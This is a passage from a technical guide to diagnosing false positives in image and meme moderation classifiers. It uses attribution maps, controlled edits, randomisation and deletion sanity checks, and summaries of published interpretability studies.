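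The results of Hasić and colleagues suggest that the methods themselves explain part of the disagreement. In their tests, the gradient method leaned towards the image and MM-SHAP towards the text, matching the directions in the two meme studies. The choice of method can matter even for a single model. Miyanishi and Nguyen found that VisualBERT leaned towards the text, while Hee and colleagues had found that it leaned towards the image.

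The comparison with text-only models and the confounder test are the stronger evidence that text matters, because neither depends on an attribution method. But the image confounders in the confounder test replaced one famous person with another, such as Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler, so a model may fail on them because it doesn't recognise the faces.

These averages don't show what caused a particular flag. Parcalabescu and Frank found that the text's share varied between items with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, even within one model and task. A developer who has read that a model depends mostly on text should still run the four combinations on the flagged post.

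## From a map to a tested cause of the false positive

Scoring the four combinations of original and substitute inputs shows whether the image, the text or their interaction caused a flag. The developer still has to find the feature responsible, such as a word, an object or a style of lettering. A Grad-CAM map or word scores can suggest one, but to confirm it the developer has to change that feature and rerun the classifier on enough posts to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

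### The procedure

The first step is to draw a random sample of false positives, because successful appeals mostly leave out errors that users didn't contest, and the highest-scoring errors leave out those near the threshold. A reviewer should then confirm that each post is harmless. For *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026), an NLP researcher rechecked 50 false positives from a hateful-meme model and judged one to be hateful.

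Copies can distort the sample because popular memes circulate in many versions, and 30 flags on one template are closer to one error than to 30. In one of Bhaskar and colleagues' tests of the vision-language model Qwen3, a single cluster of similar harmless memes with irregular fonts or capitals contained 44 false positives. The developer should count each group of copies once, or at least report how many templates the sample contains.

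The second step is to map the false positives together with matched correct decisions. For each false positive, the developer adds a correctly flagged post with a similar score and a harmless post on a similar subject that the classifier passed. All the maps should use the same method, layer and logit. If long words stand out in all three groups, the method itself probably tends to highlight long words. A word that stands out in both flagged groups but rarely in the passed posts is a better candidate for the cause.

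Next, the developer writes down the suspected cause as a prediction that could fail. For example, they might predict that replacing "dishwasher" will clear at least half of the flagged posts in which it is highlighted, and at least twice as many as a control edit. "The model overreacts to kitchen words" is too vague to test. Writing the prediction down before the test prevents the developer from adjusting the standard to fit the result.

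The edit should change only the suspected feature. A replacement word needs the same grammatical role as the original and no connection to the rule. In memes, the caption is usually part of the picture, so the classifier may receive the word as both text and pixels, in which case the developer has to change both. For an image region, a plausible background is a better replacement than a black rectangle. The generated edits described in the previous section are another option.

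The control is an edit of the same kind and size elsewhere in the same post. If the suspected word is a noun, the control should replace another noun, because almost any edit would seem to have a large effect compared with swapping "the" for "a". For both edits, the developer counts reversed flags and records the change in log-odds. The count alone can mislead, because a trivial change can reverse the flag on a post just above the threshold, while a post far above it can stay flagged after losing half of the evidence against it.

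### A batch of 200 false positives

Suppose a developer makes maps for 200 randomly chosen false positives and finds the same word highlighted in 60 of them. The developer replaces that word in all 60 posts, then restores it and replaces an unhighlighted word instead.

| Edit | Posts tested | Flags reversed | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the highlighted word | 60 | 42 | 70% | 58% to 80% |
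| Replace an unhighlighted word | 60 | 9 | 15% | 8% to 26% |

Removing the word cleared 70% of these posts, which supports a causal claim about them. The 15% shows how often a one-word change clears a post regardless of the word, perhaps because some scores were barely above the threshold. The difference of 55 percentage points, or about 33 posts, is an estimate of the word's own effect. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two edits cleared entirely different posts, the least favourable case, two equally effective edits would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tries.

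Eighteen of the 60 posts stayed flagged. The replacement may have lowered their scores without bringing them below the threshold, which the log-odds would show. Another feature may have been enough to cause the flag by itself, or the highlight may have been misleading.

The test provides no evidence about what caused the other 140 flags. So far, the word accounts for at most 42 of the 200 false positives, or 21%, so reporting that it causes 70% of them would greatly overstate its effect. The other flags may come from pictures, different words or combinations of the two. Some of the 140 posts may also contain the same word without a highlight, and the developer should replace it there too. If those flags disappear, the map failed to highlight a cause and the first count was too low.

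Two more edits would help the developer choose a fix. Inserting the word into harmless posts that the classifier passed shows whether the word can trigger a flag on its own. Replacing it in correctly flagged posts shows how many violations the classifier would miss if it gave the word less weight. If the developer considered dozens of words before choosing this one, they also need to repeat the whole test on new false positives, because picking the best of many candidates tends to overstate its effect.

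### A test with its criteria set in advance

In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, Imran (2026) carried out most of these steps on a CNN that searches radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. The CNN has no text branch, but the method would work equally well on the image branch of a moderation model.

Imran added artificial signals and interference to real recordings. One type of interference, a thin slanted line, set off false alarms in up to 62.7% of recordings. The detector found only 55.3% of the signals of the kind it was trained on. Imran then used a stated rule to choose the sample for the maps, which included 12 of these false alarms and 12 true detections with similar average scores (0.710 and 0.695). These were the highest-scoring cases of their types, so they don't represent all the errors.

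The test erased the regions that Grad-CAM ranked highest and measured how much this reduced the score increase caused by the added line. The control erased random regions of the same size. Imran decided beforehand that erasing three regions should remove at least half of the increase in at least 9 of 12 recordings.

| Group | Recordings that lost half the increase, three regions erased | Increase removed, six highest-ranked regions | Increase removed, six random regions |
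|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 3 of 12 | 85% | 0% |
| True detections with similar scores | 4 of 12 | 68% | 1% |
| True detections of bright signals | 7 of 12 | 75% | 12% |

No group met the criterion set in advance. Imran then tried six regions and labelled that result post hoc. Without the criterion, a reader would have seen only the impressive figures. The contrast with random regions is strong evidence that the highlighted areas raised the score, but a developer would want to repeat the six-region test on new recordings before relying on the 85%.

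The maps also did not distinguish false alarms from true detections, because they followed the line in both. The telescope alternates between the target star and other parts of the sky. Interference appears in both sets of recordings, while a signal from the star appears only when the telescope points at it. The detector receives only the recordings of the star, so its input lacks the information needed to distinguish interference from a signal from the star.

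A heatmap cannot mark context that the model never received. For example, a user may repost an abusive meme to condemn it, but put the condemnation in a comment that the moderation classifier doesn't receive. If the maps of false positives and correct flags look alike, the developer should check whether a person could separate the two groups using only the model's input.

### VGG-16 errors and the doctor-nurse classifier

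When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they used it to investigate photographs that VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, had misclassified. They drew one map for the correct class and one for the predicted class with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse heatmap by a finer map of individual pixels. They attributed some of the errors to ambiguities in ImageNet and concluded that predictions that seem unreasonable can have reasonable explanations. They showed four examples and did not edit the photographs, so these explanations remain hypotheses.

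Their second investigation included an intervention. They retrained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a search engine. The model did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in the final test. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the model had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. An obvious explanation was the gender imbalance in the training data, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

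Selvaraju and colleagues then added images of male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy on what they describe as a more balanced test set. In the examples they show, its maps covered white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead of faces.

The improvement after rebalancing is better evidence of gender bias than the maps alone. A control model, retrained after swapping in the same number of new images without changing the gender balance, would have made the evidence stronger, because new images might help for other reasons. Separate accuracy figures for men and women would also have helped. It isn't clear whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test set. Counting errors by gender would probably have raised the same suspicion without a heatmap. The maps were more specific, suggesting that the model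 was using the face and hair.

### The "dishwasher" and "Islamic countries" memes

In 2022, Hee and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to hateful memes. They fine-tuned VisualBERT and ViLBERT on the Hateful Memes dataset, along with a version of each that had been pretrained on captioned photographs. Each model received a meme's text and 100 image regions chosen by an object detector. Of the 500 memes in the test set, 254 were harmless.

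To compare image and text, they computed the gradients for every input, normalised them and summed them separately for each modality. The table gives the average totals. The last two columns divide the text total by 14 words, the average caption length, and the image total by 100 regions.

| Model | Text total | Image total | Text, per word | Image, per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 3.183 | 4.096 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
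| ViLBERT, trained on captions first | 3.130 | 4.145 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| VisualBERT | 3.006 | 7.705 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| VisualBERT, trained on captions first | 3.112 | 6.444 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Dividing each total by the number of words or regions shows that the average word has roughly three to six times the gradient of the average region. This supports Hee and colleagues' caution that the image totals may be higher because the models receive so many more regions than words. The correction is rough because BERT splits some words into several tokens. Neither the totals nor the averages show what caused a particular flag.

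For individual errors, they scored the words with Integrated Gradients and used attention weights to link words to image regions. They showed only the nine regions that contributed most, because 100 overlapping boxes would have covered the picture.

The first harmless meme that VisualBERT flagged shows a woman with the caption "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". "Dishwasher" and "sandwich" had high scores, and both words attended strongly to the region containing the woman. Hee and colleagues inferred that the model had probably learned to predict "hateful" when such words appear with a picture of a woman. This is consistent with a similar link they had found between "dishwasher" and a woman in a hateful meme. The dataset labels the sandwich meme harmless, but many reviewers would call it a sexist joke, which shows why labels need checking first.

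The second meme's caption is "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". The word "Islamic" stood out, but its attention to every image region was low. Hee and colleagues therefore suggested that the bias came from the text alone.

Both explanations are reasonable hypotheses from an early attempt to find out what these models had learned, but the evidence for them is two chosen examples. Hee and colleagues do not report how many harmless memes the model flagged or how many of those showed the same patterns, and they did not edit either meme to see whether the prediction changed.

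A few edits would have tested their account. For the first meme, a developer could replace "dishwasher" with "toaster", replace the woman with a man, and then make both changes. If either change alone removed the flag, the flag would depend on the combination of the word and the woman. For the second meme, the developer could replace "Islamic" with "Nordic" in one version and "goat" with "lamb" in another. "Goat" is part of a slur against Muslims that appears in the training data, so the two words together might cause the flag.

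The FBHM dataset makes some of these comparisons easier. It contains 500 base memes, each in ten versions that differ only in the group they refer to. If a model flags the harmless version about Muslims but passes the one about men, the developer has evidence that the group affected the decision, even without a map.

### Different accounts of the same error

In 2026, Dhara and Sheth compared two attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on a text classifier. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 94% accurate, but 118 of the 314 comments it flagged were false positives. They then applied both methods to representative examples, favouring confident predictions over borderline ones.

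On false positives, SHAP sometimes attributed most of the prediction to a single swear word or political term, which suggests that the model overreacts to trigger words. Integrated Gradients spread the attribution more widely, which suggests instead that the context contributed. Overreaction to trigger words calls for harmless training examples that contain them, while a problem with context may require more examples of sarcasm or political argument.

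Dhara and Sheth provide limited evidence for the contrast. The false positive they show in detail, a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton, has a SHAP chart but no Integrated Gradients scores, which they print only for a comment the model correctly passed. They also judged the explanations by reading them and did not measure faithfulness, so the study cannot show which method was right.

When the methods disagree about why a post was flagged, editing the post could show which explanation is right. If the trigger word caused the flag, replacing it should lower the log-odds much more than replacing another word. If the context mattered more, replacing the trigger word should have only a modest effect, and rephrasing the rest of the sentence should have a larger one.

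The same disagreement occurs with images. *An Explainable AI-Based Deep Learning Framework with Spatial and Multi-Head Attention* describes a model that detects bubbles in tyres. In one image where the model missed a small bubble, SHAP marked the bubble, but the Grad-CAM map was broad and strongest at the image borders. A developer with only the Grad-CAM map might conclude that the model had not responded to the bubble. In one false positive, SHAP marked a dark, round spot that looked like a bubble, so the next step would be to paint out the spot and rerun the model.

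### Flags that no single edit reverses

Few published studies appear to apply Grad-CAM to the false positives of nudity, violence or meme classifiers. In the closest recent test on memes, Bhaskar and colleagues instead hid one patch of the meme at a time and recorded whether a fine-tuned Qwen3 model's prediction changed. They tested 50 cases of each kind of correct and incorrect decision by the model.

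| What reversed the prediction | False positives | Correctly flagged memes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding text only | 4% | 2% |
| Hiding part of the picture only | 14% | 4% |
| Hiding either one | 20% | 10% |
| No single patch | 62% | 84% |

Bhaskar and colleagues interpret the 62% as evidence that the model judges these memes as a whole rather than reacting to single trigger words. Repeated cues would also give the same result. One harmless template, which GPT-5-mini and an earlier setup of Qwen3 wrongly flagged, contains "when u hate" twice. Hiding one copy leaves the other, which may be enough to keep the flag.

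The developer can check for this by hiding every copy of the suspected feature at once, or by removing the highest-ranked parts in order until the flag disappears. The control is again to remove random parts of the same size. The study had no such control, so some reversals in the table may come from damage to the image rather than the loss of a particular cue. The difference between false positives and correct flags was also not statistically significant (p = 0.092).

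In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of false positives in nudity classifiers without using maps. They tested three public classifiers on 143 artworks that platforms had censored, all of which they counted as safe. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of these works. The researchers then compared groups within a larger collection of 3,173 nudes from WikiArt. Two of the classifiers flagged nudes of women significantly more often than nudes of men. One of them, NudeNet, flagged 8.3% of the women and 5.5% of the men.

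All three classifiers flagged the same 81 works from this collection. Eleven were by Zinaida Serebriakova, who has 53 works in the collection, and only three were by Amedeo Modigliani, who has 54. Something about Serebriakova's style or choice of poses may therefore raise the score. A heatmap would be unlikely to reveal this, because it would probably highlight the body in both painters' works.

Group comparisons need the right baseline. Of the 81 works, 93% show at least one woman, but the collection has about four times as many female as male nudes, so a classifier that ignored gender would still produce a figure of around 80%. Like a map, the comparison suggests a feature to edit. Repainting a background or changing the pose while keeping the amount of visible skin the same would test whether the edited feature causes the false positive.

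### Common misreadings of maps

The most common mistake is to treat a map that highlights the right object as proof that the model classified the image for the right reason. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for four photographs of diseased plants that its model had classified correctly. The maps covered the visible damage, and the paper concludes that the model's decisions are grounded in relevant features. The maps support only the weaker claim that the model used the damaged area, because they don't show which features it responded to there.

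A map can cover the right object even when the prediction is wrong. In *Lightweight Deep Learning for Automated Dental Caries Screening from Pediatric Oral Photographs*, three networks reported cavities in healthy teeth with 92% to 100% confidence. The maps were strongest on the teeth, as they were for real cavities, so this focus on the teeth cannot explain the errors. Within the teeth, the maps covered reflections, enamel edges and shadows that resemble decay. The networks might be misclassifying reflections as decay, and a developer could test this by removing the reflections.

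The same reasoning appears in work on moderation. *A hierarchical multimodal transformer fusion network for cyberbullying detection* reports that attention maps highlighted words such as "ugly" and "useless" and meaningful regions of an attached meme. It treats this as confirmation that the model bases its predictions on meaningful evidence. But the maps would probably also highlight "useless" in a harmless complaint about a broken umbrella. Supporting the claim would require comparing these maps with maps for false positives and testing how the predictions change when the words are changed.

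A map that highlights an odd place also doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* applied Grad-CAM to a model that judges whether a face looks young. The map highlighted the background in a photograph the model classified correctly and the forehead and chin in one it got wrong, so judging the two predictions by how sensible their maps looked would have favored the incorrect prediction.

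A classifier can be confident even when its map is diffuse, though people also tend to read a diffuse map as a sign of uncertainty. The probability depends on the sum of the evidence, while the map shows how that evidence is distributed. If each of the 49 cells in a heatmap adds 0.1 to the logit, the map is evenly coloured, but the total is 4.9, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. If a single cell adds 0.5 and the rest add nothing, the map has one sharp bright spot, but the probability is only 62%.

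Word scores work the same way. In Dhara and Sheth's published example of Integrated Gradients, no word dominated. The three highest scores were 0.221 for "away", 0.195 for "war" and 0.165 for "to", although the model was 99.7% confident that the comment was harmless.

Diffuse maps can still be common among errors. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, found weaker and more diffuse maps for AI-made pictures that detectors had mistaken for human art. If those maps explained the score for "AI-made", a low score would produce weak activation. The model could still have assigned a high probability to its wrong answer, which the developer can check directly.

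A bright region can lower the score. Imran tested a signal made of short pulses, which the detector almost always missed. The maps followed the path of the pulses in all 12 recordings examined, but adding the pulses had barely changed the typical score. In 10 of the 12, erasing the highlighted regions raised the score more than erasing random ones did, so these regions contained evidence against a detection.

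## Checking that a map depends on the model

Editing posts to test a suspected cause takes time, so a developer should first check that the map suggesting that cause depends on the classifier. Some well-known heatmap methods produce almost the same map for an untrained network as for a trained one. A team can check its own maps by randomising the classifier's weights, deleting highlighted parts of the input, making changes that should not matter, and comparing several methods.

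### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can help with debugging only if it depends on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down one block at a time, and redrew the map after each step. If the map stays the same after the learned weights are gone, it does not explain the network.

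Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. Grad-CAM passed the test because its maps changed. Guided Grad-CAM failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Its fine pixel detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, which also failed when used alone. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a filter that uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to explain VGG-16's mistakes, so its failure is another reason to treat those explanations as hypotheses.

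Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on how one measures similarity. By SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, its maps stayed about as close to their originals as the maps from the two methods that failed did to theirs. Smooth, coarse maps may score high on SSIM simply because they share large plain areas.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of small image datasets, trained new models until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared their maps with those of models trained on the correct labels. The Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily mistake for a sensible explanation. This test requires a full training run, so randomising the weights is the more practical check for most teams.

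*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, compares Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad on 40 pictures of apple leaves. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The table gives the rank correlation between the original map and the map after each step.

| Parts randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
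| Also the late blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also the middle blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad partly fails the test because its maps barely changed when the weights in the layers closest to the output were randomised. For Grad-CAM, the correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation dropped immediately but never reached zero. A sensible pass criterion is therefore that these two maps correlate about as weakly as the maps of unrelated posts, which the developer can measure.

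For a multimodal classifier, the cascade should start with the fusion step and then continue into the branch that the map covers. In the ResNet-plus-BERT design, BERT computes its attention weights before the fusion step, so randomising that step cannot change a raw attention or rollout map. Both maps will change once the randomisation reaches BERT, so a team that looked only at the fully randomised network would record a pass and miss this weakness. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising a vision transformer's attention layers destroyed the maps from its own attention-based method.

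### Why a better randomisation score can mean a worse map

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should respond to the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. Their simplest argument is that a method that drew random dots would get nearly the best possible score, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity.

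Binder and colleagues showed that randomising part of a model can leave much of its behaviour intact. Skip connections in a ResNet carry earlier content past a randomised layer, as residual connections do in BERT. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits remained clearly correlated with their original values, and the maps barely changed. A faithful map should stay similar when the output does, so developers should record the logits at each randomisation step and count an unchanged map as a failure only if the output has changed.

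Strong activations also tend to survive. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, and those in one group are five times as strong. According to a theorem in the same paper, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has about a 6% chance of exceeding it. Something similar probably happens in Grad-CAM. Randomising only the layers after the last convolution changes the weights α_k but not the feature maps, so cells with strong activations tend to keep large values, positive or negative. This may explain part of the 0.39 in the table.

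Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should give only a yes or no answer. Integrated Gradients appeared to fail in some of the 2018 comparisons because those comparisons used the absolute values of its scores. When the signs were kept, the scores lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately. A developer testing word scores should therefore keep the signs.

Automated versions of the test can also be misleading. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM scored at or near zero on three such metrics, where low is good. It attributes these scores to a problem with the metrics and calls the metrics unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

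A quicker check compares the maps for two classes without changing the weights, as in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025). If the maps for "weapon" and "kitchenware" are the same, they cannot explain why the classifier chose one over the other. The check is useless for a classifier with a single logit, because the map for "harmless" is the map for "violating" with its signs reversed before the ReLU.

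### Deleting and inserting the highlighted parts

Randomisation shows whether the map changes with the model, while deletion tests whether the highlighted parts affect the score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the usual deletion procedure. Software removes pixels in order, starting with the brightest on the map, and plots the probability of the chosen class after each step. A small area under this curve is better because it means the probability fell early. The insertion curve starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

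Suppose a classifier gives a harmless meme a 0.90 probability of being hateful. The developer keeps the caption and removes the picture one fifth at a time, first in the order given by the map and then in random orders. They average the results from the random orders.

| Share of the picture removed | Map's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
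| 60% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Each area is the sum of five strips. The first strip under the map's curve is 0.2 wide and on average 0.70 high, so its area is 0.14. The map passes on this post because the area under its curve is clearly smaller than the area under the random control's curve. The random control should remove blocks of the same size as the map's regions, since removing scattered pixels damages a picture differently from removing blocks.

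If a multimodal classifier would flag a post for its caption alone, the probability might still be 0.85 with the picture gone, and almost any order would give a similar curve. The developer should first use the four combinations of original and substitute inputs to find posts where the image matters. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which evaluates attribution methods on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, runs the test once on the image alone and once on image and text together. The joint version suits flags that depend on both better.

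The choice of filler also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored region is an oval on a plain background, a classifier may label it a balloon. They start the insertion test from a blurred image to reduce this problem. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

### Masked images and retraining

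A classifier has rarely seen pictures with large grey holes, so its score may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lost evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

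ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new model on the result. If accuracy still falls sharply, the deleted pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking on this test. The study did not test Grad-CAM.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and deletion level. It also favours smooth maps, a bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls persistent. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to small photographs, Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps. Blurring those maps closed most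 of the gap. Grad-CAM enlarges a 7 by 7 grid, which always gives a smooth map, so a good ROAR score may reflect the map's smoothness more than its faithfulness.

ROAR retrains the network, which produces a different model that may not flag the same harmless posts. It can show which pixels help to predict the label across a dataset, but a developer investigating one classifier's false positives needs to test that classifier. Replacing image regions with plausible content and including a random control is usually the better compromise.

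### Recent deletion and insertion scores

On a small CNN that recognises Bangla sign language, Grad-CAM did well. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 over 200 images, against 0.211 for random deletion, and an insertion area of 0.888 against 0.605. Randomising the last layers also made the maps nearly uniform. These results are strong, but recognising a sign in a picture of a hand is much simpler than judging a meme.

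Scores also vary widely between datasets. Dekdegue and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with six image datasets. On a scale from 0 to 100, Grad-CAM's deletion area was 18.2 for ImageNet photographs and 78.2 for diseased apple leaves. No fixed value can serve as a pass mark, so a team has to compare each map's score with that of a random deletion order on its own posts.

In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the closest figures for an image-text model. They tested CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder. For the image maps, they removed or restored pixels and measured how often CLIP picked the right ImageNet class. For the text maps, they removed or restored up to five words of a caption and measured how well CLIP found the matching picture.

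| Method | Image, deletion | Image, insertion | Text, deletion | Text, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw last-layer attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.284 | 0.007 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.100 | 0.129 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Grad-ECLIP, which Zhao and colleagues propose, has the best score in every column. Among the older methods, gradient-weighted relevance scores better than rollout on both inputs, which supports using it for text maps. Raw attention ranks the words very badly.

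A deletion area larger than the insertion area does not necessarily mean that Grad-CAM failed. The image test stopped after half of the pixels, so the deletion images always kept at least half of the picture and the insertion images never regained more than half. Deleting and inserting pixels in random order would probably produce the same pattern. Without a random control, the figures support a ranking of the methods but do not show whether Grad-CAM did better than chance.

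*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compares 11 existing attribution methods on generative vision-language models and finds none consistently faithful. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients did poorly. If a moderation team replaces a CNN with such a model, a heatmap method validated on the old classifier may not work on the new one.

### Stability under changes that should not matter

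A developer can resize a post's picture slightly, recompress it or move it by a few pixels, then redraw the map. The comparison is fair only if the log-odds stay nearly the same. The map passes if its brightest regions stay on the same content and the two maps are much more alike than the maps of unrelated posts. The developer should allow for small shifts in the map, because on a 7 by 7 grid, moving the picture by half a cell can move a bright patch into the neighbouring cell.

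A stricter version changes the input and the model together so that their effects cancel out. For example, the developer adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the first layer to compensate. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that the model then behaves the same by design, so any change in the map is unwanted. Grad-CAM should pass almost automatically because it uses only later layers, where the values are the same apart from possible effects at the image's border. Methods that multiply gradients by pixel values can fail.

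A map that always highlights the centre of the image is useless, but it is stable enough to pass every test so far in this subsection. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) helps to rule out such maps with the opposite check, which scrambles the pixels and tests whether the map changes, as it should.

The choice of layer can matter more than small changes to the input. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers that Grad-ECLIP combines. They scored the maps by insertion area minus deletion area, both based on how well CLIP found the right picture for a caption.

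| Layers combined, counting back from the last | Image map | Text map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 4 | −0.044 | 0.025 |
| 8 | −0.183 | 0.030 |

The image map was best with one layer and the text map with eight, so the best setting for one branch can be a poor choice for the other. A map can change with the layer without being wrong, because the layers encode different things. But if the suspected cause appears at only one of several reasonable layers, the map is weak evidence for it. The developer should choose the layer using a separate set of posts, as with Grad-CAM on vision transformers.

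Retraining the classifier from a different random starting point is the stability test that takes the most computation. The developer compares the original and retrained models' maps only for posts that both models flag with similar confidence. If the maps differ, the method may be unstable, or the models may have learned different shortcuts, in which case both maps could be right. The developer can investigate by editing the post. If replacing "dishwasher" clears the post in one model but not in the other, the models themselves differ.

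This comparison can also help the developer choose a fix. A cause that appears in all five of five retrained models probably comes from the data, and the developer should look there first. If it appears in only one, collecting new examples may be less useful than training again or averaging several models. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) uses a related idea to compare whole models. Its metric is inspired by algorithmic stability, which concerns how much a trained model depends on the particular examples in its training set.

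### Agreement between methods

Many developers draw a second kind of map and trust the first more if the two match. They can measure agreement by computing the rank correlation between the maps or the overlap between the brightest tenth of each. Dekdegue and colleagues built Fusion-CAM on the hypothesis that agreement between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM indicates reliable evidence.

Agreement between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM is doubtful evidence that a map depends on the model, because the two methods are not independent. Both add up the same feature maps and are open to HiResCAM's objection, so they can make the same mistake. They can also agree because both follow the edges in the picture. A team should include an edge detector and a plain central spot as controls. If Grad-CAM agrees with the central spot as well as it does with Score-CAM, its agreement with Score-CAM is not evidence about the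 model.

Agreement between methods is more useful when the methods are less alike. Occlusion, for instance, uses no gradients or feature maps, although its results depend on what fills the covered region.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. In the earlier example where either "dishwasher" or "sandwich" was enough to trigger the flag, the plain gradient and SHAP gave different scores, and both were correct.

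Tests of faithfulness can disagree, so the choice of test could change which method looks best. Guided Backpropagation does badly on the test that randomizes the model's weights. But it clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues covered the highlighted patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. A method that mostly traces edges can still find the object, and covering the object lowers the model's score.

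Disagreement between methods helps a developer choose which posts to investigate. If three methods highlight the same word in 150 of 200 false positives and different words in the other 50, the developer can test the shared word first and examine those 50 by hand. The developer can then decide between the methods by editing the posts and checking the classifier's output, which a vote among the methods cannot replace.

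### What a pass establishes

If a map passes the randomisation test, it depends on the model's weights, and if it passes the deletion test, the regions it highlights affect the model's score. Neither test identifies the cause of an error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task. A developer can also train a model so that its maps mislead while its predictions stay almost the same.

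Suppose a classifier flags a harmless gym photograph as nudity and the Grad-CAM map covers the torso. The map changes when the developer randomises the weights, and occlusion highlights the same area. Deleting the torso lowers the score, while recompressing the picture makes no difference. The classifier might still be responding to bare shoulders, a skin-coloured shirt or the pose, and a correctly flagged photograph could produce the same map. To find out which feature triggered the flag, the developer would have to recolour the shirt, cover the shoulders and change the pose in separate edits.

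## Testing the maps where the right answer is known

When a classifier flags a harmless gym photograph, nobody knows the true cause, so the map can't be checked against it. To create a case where the cause is known, researchers add a cue, such as a logo, to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained model depends on it, and check whether the map highlights it. An easier method is to have people outline the important objects by hand and compare the map with the outlines. Planting a cue is the stronger test, because outlines record what people consider important and the model may have used something else.

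### Four planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but not Grad-CAM.

| Fault | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods emphasised the background |
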